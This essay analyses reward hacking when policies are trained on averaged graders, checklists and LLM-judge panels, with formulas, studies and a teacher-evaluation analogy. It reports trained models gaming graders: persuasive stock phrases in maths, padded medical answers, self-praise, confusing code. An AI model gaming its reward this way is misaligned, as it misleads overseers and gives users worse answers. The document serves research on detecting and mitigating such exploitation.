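When a policy can exploit one grader's faults, developers can add more graders. For example, a checklist, two model judges and a nurse could each score a medical answer, and developers could train the policy on the average. Whether this works depends mainly on how many faults the graders share.

### Averaging scores before anyone trains on them

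Suppose that $k$ graders each score an answer, and that grader $i$'s score is

$$x_i = C + S + E_i.$$

Here $C$ is the construct, the quality of the advice. $S$ is the shared error, which affects every grader equally, such as a bias toward long and confident answers. $E_i$ is grader $i$'s own error, perhaps a bias toward bulleted lists. Let $C$ have variance 1, $S$ variance $s^2$ and each $E_i$ variance $e^2$, and assume that all of them are independent. Averaging leaves $C$ and $S$ as they were but divides the variance of the individual errors by $k$. The correlation between the average score and the construct is therefore

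$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2 + e^2/k}}.$$

With a shared error variance of $s^2 = 0.5$ and an independent error variance of $e^2 = 1.5$ per grader, one grader's score correlates 0.58 with quality and the average of five correlates 0.75. Adding more graders cannot raise the correlation above 0.82, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same limit as an effective number of graders. If any two graders' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ graders are worth only

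$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

graders with independent errors. In the example $\rho$ is 0.5/2, or 0.25, so ten graders are worth about three, and an unlimited number would be worth four. In a test with real reward models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers had to measure errors against another model's scores, and noise in that yardstick looks exactly like an error that the whole panel shares.

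Close agreement among graders isn't evidence that their shared error is small. Their scores differ only because of their individual errors, so the spread between them would be the same whether $s^2$ was 0 or 50. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If every grader gives long answers one point too many, the scores are the same as accurate graders would give if long answers really were one point better. Developers need some outside measure of quality to tell the two cases apart.

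### Training on the average

Now let the policy change its answers. It can improve their quality by an amount $a$, exploit the shared error by $b$, or exploit grader $i$'s own error by $g_i$. The average score then rises by

$$a + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i g_i.$$

Averaging the scores of ten graders cuts the reward for a trick that fools only one of them to a tenth of what it would be with that grader alone, but it doesn't reduce the reward for a trick that fools all ten.

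Suppose that the changes have a total cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(4a^2 + b^2 + \sum_i g_i^2\Big).$$

Many training runs penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point, and for small changes that penalty is roughly quadratic, like this one. The 4 reflects an assumption that getting a diagnosis right is harder than sounding confident. The policy does best if it increases each change until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which gives $a = 1/4$, $b = 1$ and $g_i = 1/k$. The individual errors together then add $1/k$ to the score, so the construct's share of the gain is

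$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1 + 1/k}.$$

| Graders | Correlation with quality before training | Rise in average score | Construct's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 2.25 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.45 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 18.5% |
| No limit | 0.82 | 1.25 | 20% |

With ten graders, quality accounts for 61% of the variance in average scores before training, but only 18.5% of the score improvement from training. The first figure depends on how much the graders' errors vary among ordinary answers, and the second on how easily a policy can exploit those errors. A shared error that hardly shows in ordinary answers can still account for most of the improvement if it is easy to exploit.

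Quality improves by 0.25 in every row of the table. The extra graders only remove some of the false gain. They improve quality slightly more if the total amount the policy can change is fixed, because some of the change that would have gone into fooling individual graders then goes into quality. If that total is set to the amount the policy changed with one grader, going from one grader to ten raises the improvement in quality from 0.25 to 0.32.

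Choosing graders with less in common helps much more than adding similar ones. With ten graders, the construct's share would be 42% if the shared error were as hard to exploit as quality is to improve.

The same arithmetic applies when the indicators measure different parts of the construct. If diagnosis takes four times as much effort to improve as formatting and both have the same weight, formatting will improve four times as much. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in language models, where a fixed weighted sum of rewards can steer training toward the easier parts even when each reward is meaningful. In one experiment the answers became much shorter, which suggests that the policy had converged on brief answers in the right format.

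### What every indicator leaves out

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed how to pay an employee who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others if the tasks compete for the employee's time, as when teachers paid for test scores neglect untested topics. The employer may then do better with a small bonus or a fixed salary, even if the measurements are accurate.

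The calculation above can't produce that result, because it assumes that making one kind of change doesn't make another harder. Halving the reward would halve every change and leave the construct's share unchanged. Weaker incentives improve the balance only if raising the score detracts from what the score omits.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a reward that depends on only some of the attributes people value, in a world where limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. If an optimizer maximizes this reward and settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and get a higher score.

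Their example is a site that recommends content. The owners value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The site's total value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can't add up to more than 100 because users have limited attention. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 18. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, optimization can first raise the total to 20, with all four attributes at 5. But it continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, leaving a total of 14.1. Adding well-being to the reward raises the final total to 17.3, which is still below the starting value.

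A second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome becomes worse than any given level. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state of the world that is either impossible or worse than that level, which tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the result holds for every continuous reward that increases with each attribute it includes, whatever method the optimizer uses.

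Real training stops well before the limit, and we can't tell from the theorem how soon the decline begins. The theorem also applies only when there is a real trade-off. Adding ten more warnings to a medical model's answer will probably make it less clear, but learning to diagnose better may not.

If every indicator omits the same attribute, the indicators share an error, so ten checklists with the same gap are no safer in this respect than one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the optimizer leave all the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably designed reward is a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to keep revising the reward so that it always covers the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. This is guaranteed to help only if the optimizer moves in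 small steps and doesn't waste resources.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) also draws on economics to argue that some gap between the metric and the construct will remain. Complete contracts are impossible or too expensive to write, and the paper argues that reward designers face the same difficulty and should plan for it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a stronger argument about very capable systems with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. It argues that a safe reward would have to carry an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. Adding a grader to a set of nine would supply very little of that information if its scores mostly repeated theirs. The paper also finds that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount makes its results valuable as well as safe.

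### Rare but enormous errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors in a metric can defeat the usual penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. Some policies can then get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and giving answers that are no better. For example, if the grader overrates one answer in every 200 by 1,000 points, the average score rises by 5 points. With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same 5 points from ever rarer and larger errors, and the penalty shrinks toward zero.

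By contrast, if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then quality rises without limit as developers relax the penalty.

The errors must be independent of quality here, not just average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader scores answers exactly right if their quality is above 1 or below −1, but its errors on the rest are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An answer of quality 1 then has a 0.6% chance of scoring above 6, while only about one answer in a billion has a quality above 6, so nearly all the highest scores go to answers whose quality is at most 1. As developers select more strictly by score, the average quality of the selected answers levels off at about 1 instead of rising without limit.

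To see which case applies in practice, Kwa's team examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. The team also searched directly for overrated texts and found none extreme enough to exploit in this way. Experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that overoptimization happens anyway, and Kwa's team suspects this is because error and quality are not independent.

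Averaging several graders' scores does little to protect against heavy-tailed errors. If one grader out of ten overrates an answer by 1,000 points, the average still rises by 100. Capping each grader's score prevents this, and checklist scores between 0 and 1 are already capped. But a cap can also remove real information. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

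### Training with a known correlation

Developers may have a rough idea of how well their metric tracks quality on ordinary answers. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this relationship. A metric is a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the behavior of some base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimizes the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, average traffic speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained on it block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves quickly while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

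The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved. To calculate it for single answers, we take how many times likelier each of the new policy's answers has become, average this over those answers and subtract 1.

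Suppose a policy learns to give only answers that used to score above its median. Each of these is now twice as likely, so $\chi^2 = 1$, and if scores follow a normal distribution, the average score rises by 0.80 standard deviations. With one grader from the earlier example, $r$ is 0.58 and the score would have to rise by more than 0.82 to guarantee that quality improved, so quality might have fallen. With five graders, $r$ is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.67, so quality must have risen by at least 0.18 standard deviations. With more graders, developers can therefore train somewhat harder before they lose the guarantee.

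Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on this formula in five environments. In all five, unrestricted training on the proxy did worse than the base policy. In one, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The true reward depends on the patients' health, but the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. The base policy scored −73 (in thousands) on the true reward, and unrestricted training scored −599. With the penalty, the score was −48, close to the −43 from training on the true reward itself. Penalizing changes in the patients' condition as well as in the policy's actions was important, because slightly smaller doses can add up to dangerous blood sugar. Penalizing changes in the actions alone gave no improvement over the base policy.

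A more cautious method is to train against the worst reward that is consistent with the known correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve for that worst case and obtain the objective

$$r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

In the example with five graders, this raises the guaranteed improvement only from 0.18 to 0.19. But in experiments, policies trained on it did better in the worst case than those trained with the earlier penalty and stayed competitive on the true reward.

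Neither guarantee covers behavior that the base policy never shows, because a correlation measured on its answers gives no information about other kinds of answer. The worst-case reward for such behavior can be arbitrarily bad. Developers also rarely know $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They point out that the earlier study chose the strength of its penalty using the true reward, which developers can't do in practice.

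### Mean, minimum, or mean minus spread

Developers can also combine scores in other ways than by averaging them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), compare the mean with two more pessimistic rules. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. All three are special or approximate cases of

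$$-\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-x_i/\beta}\Big).$$

This formula can be read as describing an adversary who shifts weight toward the graders with the lowest scores, subject to a penalty scaled by $\beta$. When $\beta$ is very large, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. In between, if the scores are roughly normal, the result is close to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

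Suppose ten graders mark three answers out of 10:

| Answer | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: all ten give 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fools eight graders: eight give 9, two give 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Fools everyone: all ten give 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Of the three rules, only the mean ranks the answer that fools eight graders above the sound one. But all three rank the answer that fools every grader first, so none of them protects against an error that all the graders share.

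In the effort calculation, the mean and the minimum lead to the same behavior when every grader is equally hard to fool. They differ if one of the ten takes, say, a hundredth of the effort to fool. Under the mean, the policy exploits that grader so heavily that the construct's share of the gain falls from 18.5% to 10.7%, no better than with a single ordinary grader. Under the minimum, fooling only one grader doesn't raise the reward, and the construct's share stays at about 18%.

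Taking the minimum lets one needlessly harsh or erratic grader decide the reward. Hahami and colleagues cite experiments in which the minimum did worse than the mean when the panel was small or its members made similar mistakes. Subtracting the variance can also lower the reward too much. With the full variance instead of half, the answer that fools eight graders would get −2.8, although no grader gave it less than 1.

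In practice, the choice of rule may matter less than the choice of graders. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems and compared six rules, including these three. None of the other rules picked correct answers significantly more often than the plain mean. The test was weak, though, because only 3% of the answers were correct.

### Errors that do no harm

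Some scoring errors do so little harm that they don't need a defense. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by their effect on training. Because training mainly strengthens answers that score above the policy's current average, a wrong score below that average usually does no harm, unless the answer is actually one of the best. Errors on answers the policy hardly ever gives also have little effect, at least for a limited period of training.

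A grading error can also help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a decent answer 0.8 and everything else −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to give the decent answer than the best one. Accurate rewards first make the decent answer dominant, so the policy rarely tries anything else and can take an extremely long time to find the best answer. A grader that wrongly gives the decent answer −1 prevents this. The proof covers a single question and a policy much simpler than a language model, and the effect also depends on how similar the two answers are.

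This helps explain why a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well training on it will go. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that their theory classes as harmless, its correlation with the improvement from training stayed below 0.4. They measured improvement with another reward model, so that figure also has some error.

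The same trap affects the choice between the mean and the minimum. With two pass-or-fail indicators, the mean gives half credit for passing one, while the minimum gives credit only for passing both. The researchers trained a small model to follow two instructions at once, one of which could be to start its response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, training on the mean could teach it only that one, while training on the minimum could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either method usually worked. In some cases only the mean worked, so developers need to check what the model can already do before they decide how to combine its scores.

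## What happened when models were trained on several indicators

Averaging graders' scores should remove the errors the graders don't share and leave the ones they do. Researchers first tested this on ensembles, which are groups of reward models whose scores are combined. Two studies from late 2023 reached different conclusions.

### Why two early studies disagreed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adapted the overoptimization experiment of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model stands in for human judgment. Coste and colleagues trained five smaller reward models on the large model's labels. All five started from the same language model and learned from the same data, and differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the layer that produces the score. In some experiments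 the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at least that much.

Choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers with an ensemble of five reward models, instead of a single one, improved the final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the average of the five scores still led to overoptimization, but selecting by the lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among them, did not.

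In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced quality considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their average, but only about 20% when it trained with the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the average was evidently moving toward answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

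Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built more varied ensembles and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, so each was also trained on a different sample of text, and made five reward models from each. On summaries of Reddit posts, a larger evaluator rated the summary chosen by a single reward model above the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members did not. All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, so an accuracy test would not have shown which ensemble was better.

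But even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent five undesirable changes in the models' outputs. In the human preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of answers contained lists, and people preferred these answers about as often as they rejected them. After training on an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so the scores did not reveal the problem.

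The first study was probably more optimistic because of where its labels came from. Variety among the ensemble members can't explain the difference, since the first study's ensembles were less varied. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the large reward model was correct by definition, so if it overrated long answers, long answers counted as better. The remaining errors came largely from the small models' limited training and the randomly reversed labels, and different seeds can respond to those differently. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, which had slight tendencies, such as favoring longer summaries, and all the reward models learned and exaggerated them. They also checked their results with a model that had not been trained on the preference data, and found more reward hacking than with their main evaluator.

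The label noise also made the five members disagree more, which helps explain why the cautious rules mattered so much in the first study. In the second study the rules gave similar results, though taking the minimum was generally worse than the others.

Averaging also has some theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough on the untrained model's answers. It also derives the rate at which averaging reward models from different training runs improves the match. Averaging doesn't help with a bias, such as overrating lists, if every run produces it.

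### Judges from different developers

Two studies from 2026 found that language models from different companies can share enough errors to misdirect a policy's training, even though they should have less in common than reward models with different seeds.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. A judge read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". At first the model served as its own judge. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as when it was trained with the correct answers. But when training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with phrases like "the only logical conclusion is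 that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the verdicts of the model itself and three others, from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy learned to produce stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

The other study traced a shared error in more detail. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if it didn't, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. One judge, which the researchers had set to be strict, doubted answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. The model correctly named 12 such capitals in the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other capitals of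 former states it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of these cases, which shows that it had not forgotten them.

A majority vote of five judges from five developers did not solve the problem. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two models trained on it refused 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals.

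A judge's mistakes about individual answers spread much less. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model learned to repeat it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. This makes voting less useful than it looks, because it is best at removing isolated mistakes, which do little damage beyond the training questions. Voting may not remove a doubt about a whole category, since several judges may share it, and a policy can easily learn such a doubt as a general rule. However, this evidence comes from short factual questions, and in one attempt on a different task the judges' rejections did not cluster in categories.

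### A better grader and an incomplete checklist

Checklists also combine many indicators. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the checklists averaged about 26 items per question, but a single grader applied all the items. The experiments measured the grader's mistakes separately from the checklist's omissions.

The reward formula extends the one that Gunjal and colleagues used to allow penalties:

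$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

As before, $w_j$ is an item's weight and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader marks it as met. Suppose a checklist gives 5 points for naming a drug interaction, 3 for telling the patient whom to call and −2 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that names the interaction and recommends the unsafe dose scores 5 out of 10. The same answer without the unsafe dose would score 7. Every weight in the training data was positive, although some items gave credit for avoiding a fault.

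The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each subject they compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong grader's verdicts matched those of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) 92% of the time. The panel was not used in training.

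Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for items that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated an exploitation rate:

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited items that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited items}}.$$

If the policy gained credit for items worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejected 13 points' worth, the rate would be 65%.

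| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same increase in medicine with the weak grader. Because the rate counts only new credits, it can rise as honest improvements run out, even if undeserved credits are no more numerous than before. The weak grader did produce some real progress. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training grader's score went on rising. (The study also derives a signal for when to stop training.)

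Some of the credits the panel rejected may have been deserved. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' grades about as well as the individual panel models did. GPT-4o-mini matched them less well, which supports the conclusion that many of its extra credits were mistakes.

The strong grader made only about a seventh as many disputed awards as the weak one, but both went wrong in the same ways. In about 36% of cases the grader gave full credit for part of an item, such as two of three required examples. In another 35% it credited something the answer had not stated, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In the rest it accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific point. These proportions hardly changed between subjects or during training. The two graders didn't necessarily make their mistakes on the same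 answers, so averaging them might still help. But a policy that learned to write suggestively vague answers could get undeserved credit from both.

The researchers then asked whether the strong grader had produced better medical answers. They had the three panel models compare the trained model with the original, once with the checklist and once without it. With the checklist, the panel preferred the trained model on about 86% of questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the original on about 78%. These are the average ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7:

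| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the checklists' weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they satisfied fell slightly. The answers became nearly three times as long and made more claims, including more false ones.

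The two failures correspond to Messick's two kinds of invalidity. Undeserved credit is construct-irrelevant variance, because an answer can gain points by sounding as if it covers a checklist item. Having too few items about errors and padding is construct underrepresentation. A more accurate grader reduces the first problem but can't give weight to qualities the checklist omits. It still helped overall, and in medicine, one panel model's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one.

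The comparison without the checklist favored the original model's style, because its instructions told the judges to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they still bias the result. Each setting also had only one training run, and no doctors took part in the comparison. In a repeat on questions from HealthBench, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, and the judges without a checklist preferred the original on 57% of the questions where they had a clear preference. HealthBench's checklists give more weight to avoiding faults (about 22%), but its questions are also different, so this result doesn't prove that better-balanced checklists would have prevented the decline.

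Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced irrelevant variance by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's checklist score whenever an answer contained a particular feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight settings the policy learned to exploit the bonus. Exploitation began as early as step 68 in one case and as late as step 478 in another, and it began earlier when answers with the feature also tended to be good. A model rewarded for praising itself ended with a HealthBench score of 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. So a policy can learn to exploit a flawed indicator even when the same reward includes a sound one.

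### Teachers rated on several measures

American schools tried a similar remedy. In 2009 *The Widget Effect*, a report by The New Teacher Project, found that school districts rated nearly all their teachers satisfactory. With federal encouragement, most states then introduced ratings that combined classroom observation with measures of pupils' progress, often on state tests. These methods have different weaknesses. Observers can be too generous to colleagues, and coaching can raise test scores, but coaching pupils for a test doesn't automatically impress an observer.

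The ratings changed less than reformers had hoped. In *Revisiting the Widget Effect*, Kraft and Gilmour (2017) collected results from 24 states with new teacher evaluation systems. In the vast majority of these states, fewer than 1% of teachers received the lowest rating. The share rated below "proficient" ranged from 0.7% to 28.7%. In one urban district, evaluators believed more than three times as many teachers were below proficient as they rated below it. In interviews, principals said this was because they lacked time to support teachers with low ratings, found the conversations uncomfortable or doubted they could find better replacements.

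A lenient observer can cancel the effect of a test on teachers' final ratings. Suppose observation counts for 60% and pupils' progress on the test for 40%, both on a scale from 1 to 4, and a teacher needs 2.5 to be satisfactory. If the principal gives everyone 3.5 for observation, even a teacher with the lowest possible score for progress gets $0.6 \times 3.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.5$ and passes.

Pupils' achievement didn't improve on average either. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) compared states that introduced the reforms at different times. The estimated effect was close to zero and precise enough to rule out an improvement as small as 0.015 standard deviations. No Child Left Behind, which relied on test scores, had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations.

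Washington, D.C., did better with a system that used observers from outside the school as well as principals and had large consequences, including dismissal and higher pay. Dee and Wyckoff (2015), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, studied teachers whose ratings fell just below the level that put their jobs at risk. More of them left, and those who stayed raised their next rating by 0.27 standard deviations. That gain was on the rewarded measure, so it could include inflation. A later study by Adnot and colleagues found that replacing low-rated teachers raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.21 standard deviations, although these were scores on the district's own tests. Outside observers may have made the ratings more informative, but the city also acted on them more forcefully than most states did, and the evidence doesn't separate the two explanations.

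A model grader that passes nearly every answer provides as little information as a principal who gives every teacher the same mark, even though the model has no colleagues to protect. Adding it to a panel therefore adds little real variety.

### Which additions helped

The most effective additions gave the grader evidence that the other graders lacked. After four judges failed to prevent the collapse in mathematics, Rentschler and Roberts showed a judge the correct answers to a small share of the training problems. With 10% of the answers, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training run, and with 1% it declined slightly.

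The reward is the logarithm of the probability that a judge gives an answer, which may explain why so few known answers were enough. If a judge that can see the correct answer gives a wrong one a probability of 0.001, the reward is $\ln 0.001$, about −6.9. Persuading an ordinary judge to raise its probability from 0.90 to 0.99 gains only about 0.1. A wrong answer to one problem with a known answer can therefore cancel the gains from about 70 successful attempts at persuasion. A reward that only ranges from 0 to 1 might need many more known answers.

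A grader can help even if it is no more knowledgeable than the policy, as long as it doesn't make the judges' common errors. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, the researchers used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Two models trained this way refused just 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals of former states that they could answer correctly before training. Across six combinations of model and question set, the method's average score was within 0.2 points (out of 100) of the average from training on the real answer key. It did noticeably worse in one combination, where the model was often confidently wrong, so developers need some correct answers to choose a suitable threshold for agreement.

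Checks aimed at a known exploit have also worked. According to *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to insert increasingly complex code into its output, which confused the model that judged it. A separate style check, the same for every task, stopped this. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), a combined reward for medical questions reduced how often models gave the answer directly or ignored the required structure, while accuracy remained good. In both cases the designers already knew about the exploit, so the results don't show that such checks would catch one nobody had noticed.

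Adding more seeds, more judges with similar training or more items for one judge to read helped less. Going from four to five reward models made little difference in most of the experiments by Coste and colleagues. None of these studies ran a controlled comparison of long and short checklists, but a 26-item checklist did not protect the medical model, because the same grader read every item and most of them rewarded adding content. An item that penalized false statements would have measured something new, provided that the grader could recognize them.

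For medical advice, a program that checks doses against a drug database would probably add more than another language model using the same checklist, and so would asking patients what they intend to do after reading an answer. The program could catch an answer that sounds thorough but gives the wrong dose, and the patients' replies could reveal that an answer left them unsure whether to go to hospital.

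## Measures kept out of training

Developers can ask patients what they intend to do after reading an answer, then either add the replies to the reward or leave them out of training and compare them with the rewarded score afterwards. A held-out indicator is a measure of the construct that developers never use to train or select a model, and it serves the same purpose for a model as an audit test does for a school.

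### What the comparison can reveal

Suppose training raises the rewarded score by 20 points. Better advice accounts for 5 of them, a flaw that the held-out measure shares accounts for 9, and a flaw found only in the training grader accounts for 6. On the same scale, the held-out measure rises by 14. If $a$ is the improvement in quality, $b$ the gain from the shared error and $g$ the gain from the training grader's own error, the difference between the two rises is

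$$(a + b + g) - (a + b) = g.$$

The comparison shows 6 points of inflation when the actual amount is 15. This is why the parallel test form in the 1991 school district missed inflation.

The held-out measure must also measure the same construct as the metric. If a checklist covers the accuracy of medical advice and the held-out measure covers its politeness, a gap between them is not evidence that the checklist score is inflated. And nobody may optimize for the held-out measure, because its errors would then start to grow too.

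All these requirements are hard to meet at once. New questions with checklists written in the usual way measure the same thing as the training checklists but probably share their flaws. Patients' later health shares few of those flaws, but it depends on much besides the advice, so a critic can object that it measures something else. Defenders of state tests make the same objection to NAEP.

### Audit questions inside the exam

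NAEP also has practical drawbacks, since it covers only three grades, isn't given every year and uses a different scale from the state tests. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed self-monitoring assessments, which put the audit inside the high-stakes exam. Most questions would be the usual kind, and a few would avoid the patterns teachers can prepare for.

Content audit items cover material that matters to the construct but that the exam usually omits. Style audit items cover familiar material in an unfamiliar form. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, the report on the first trials. If the exam's questions on the Pythagorean theorem always have whole-number answers, an audit item might allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. Pupils who had only memorized the 3:4:5 ratio would do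 much worse on it than on the usual questions.

Before writing such items, examiners have to decide what the scores should show. Soon after the No Child Left Behind Act, a panel convened by NAEP's governing board concluded that any growth on NAEP should confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differ in format and difficulty. By that rule, a tiny gain on NAEP would confirm an enormous one on the state test. Koretz and Béguin object that format is usually irrelevant to what people want to know about pupils, so a gain that depends on it threatens validity and doesn't excuse the difference between the two tests' gains.

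Examiners also have to decide when to add the audit items. If they add them in the first year, they can put all the questions on one scale before anyone has coached pupils for the test. But they can't yet see which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers will get to know the audit items too. Koretz and Béguin suggest giving the items to only a sample of pupils at first, or rotating several sets. Examiners who wait a few years can target the tricks in published guides, but by then coaching may already have distorted the scale.

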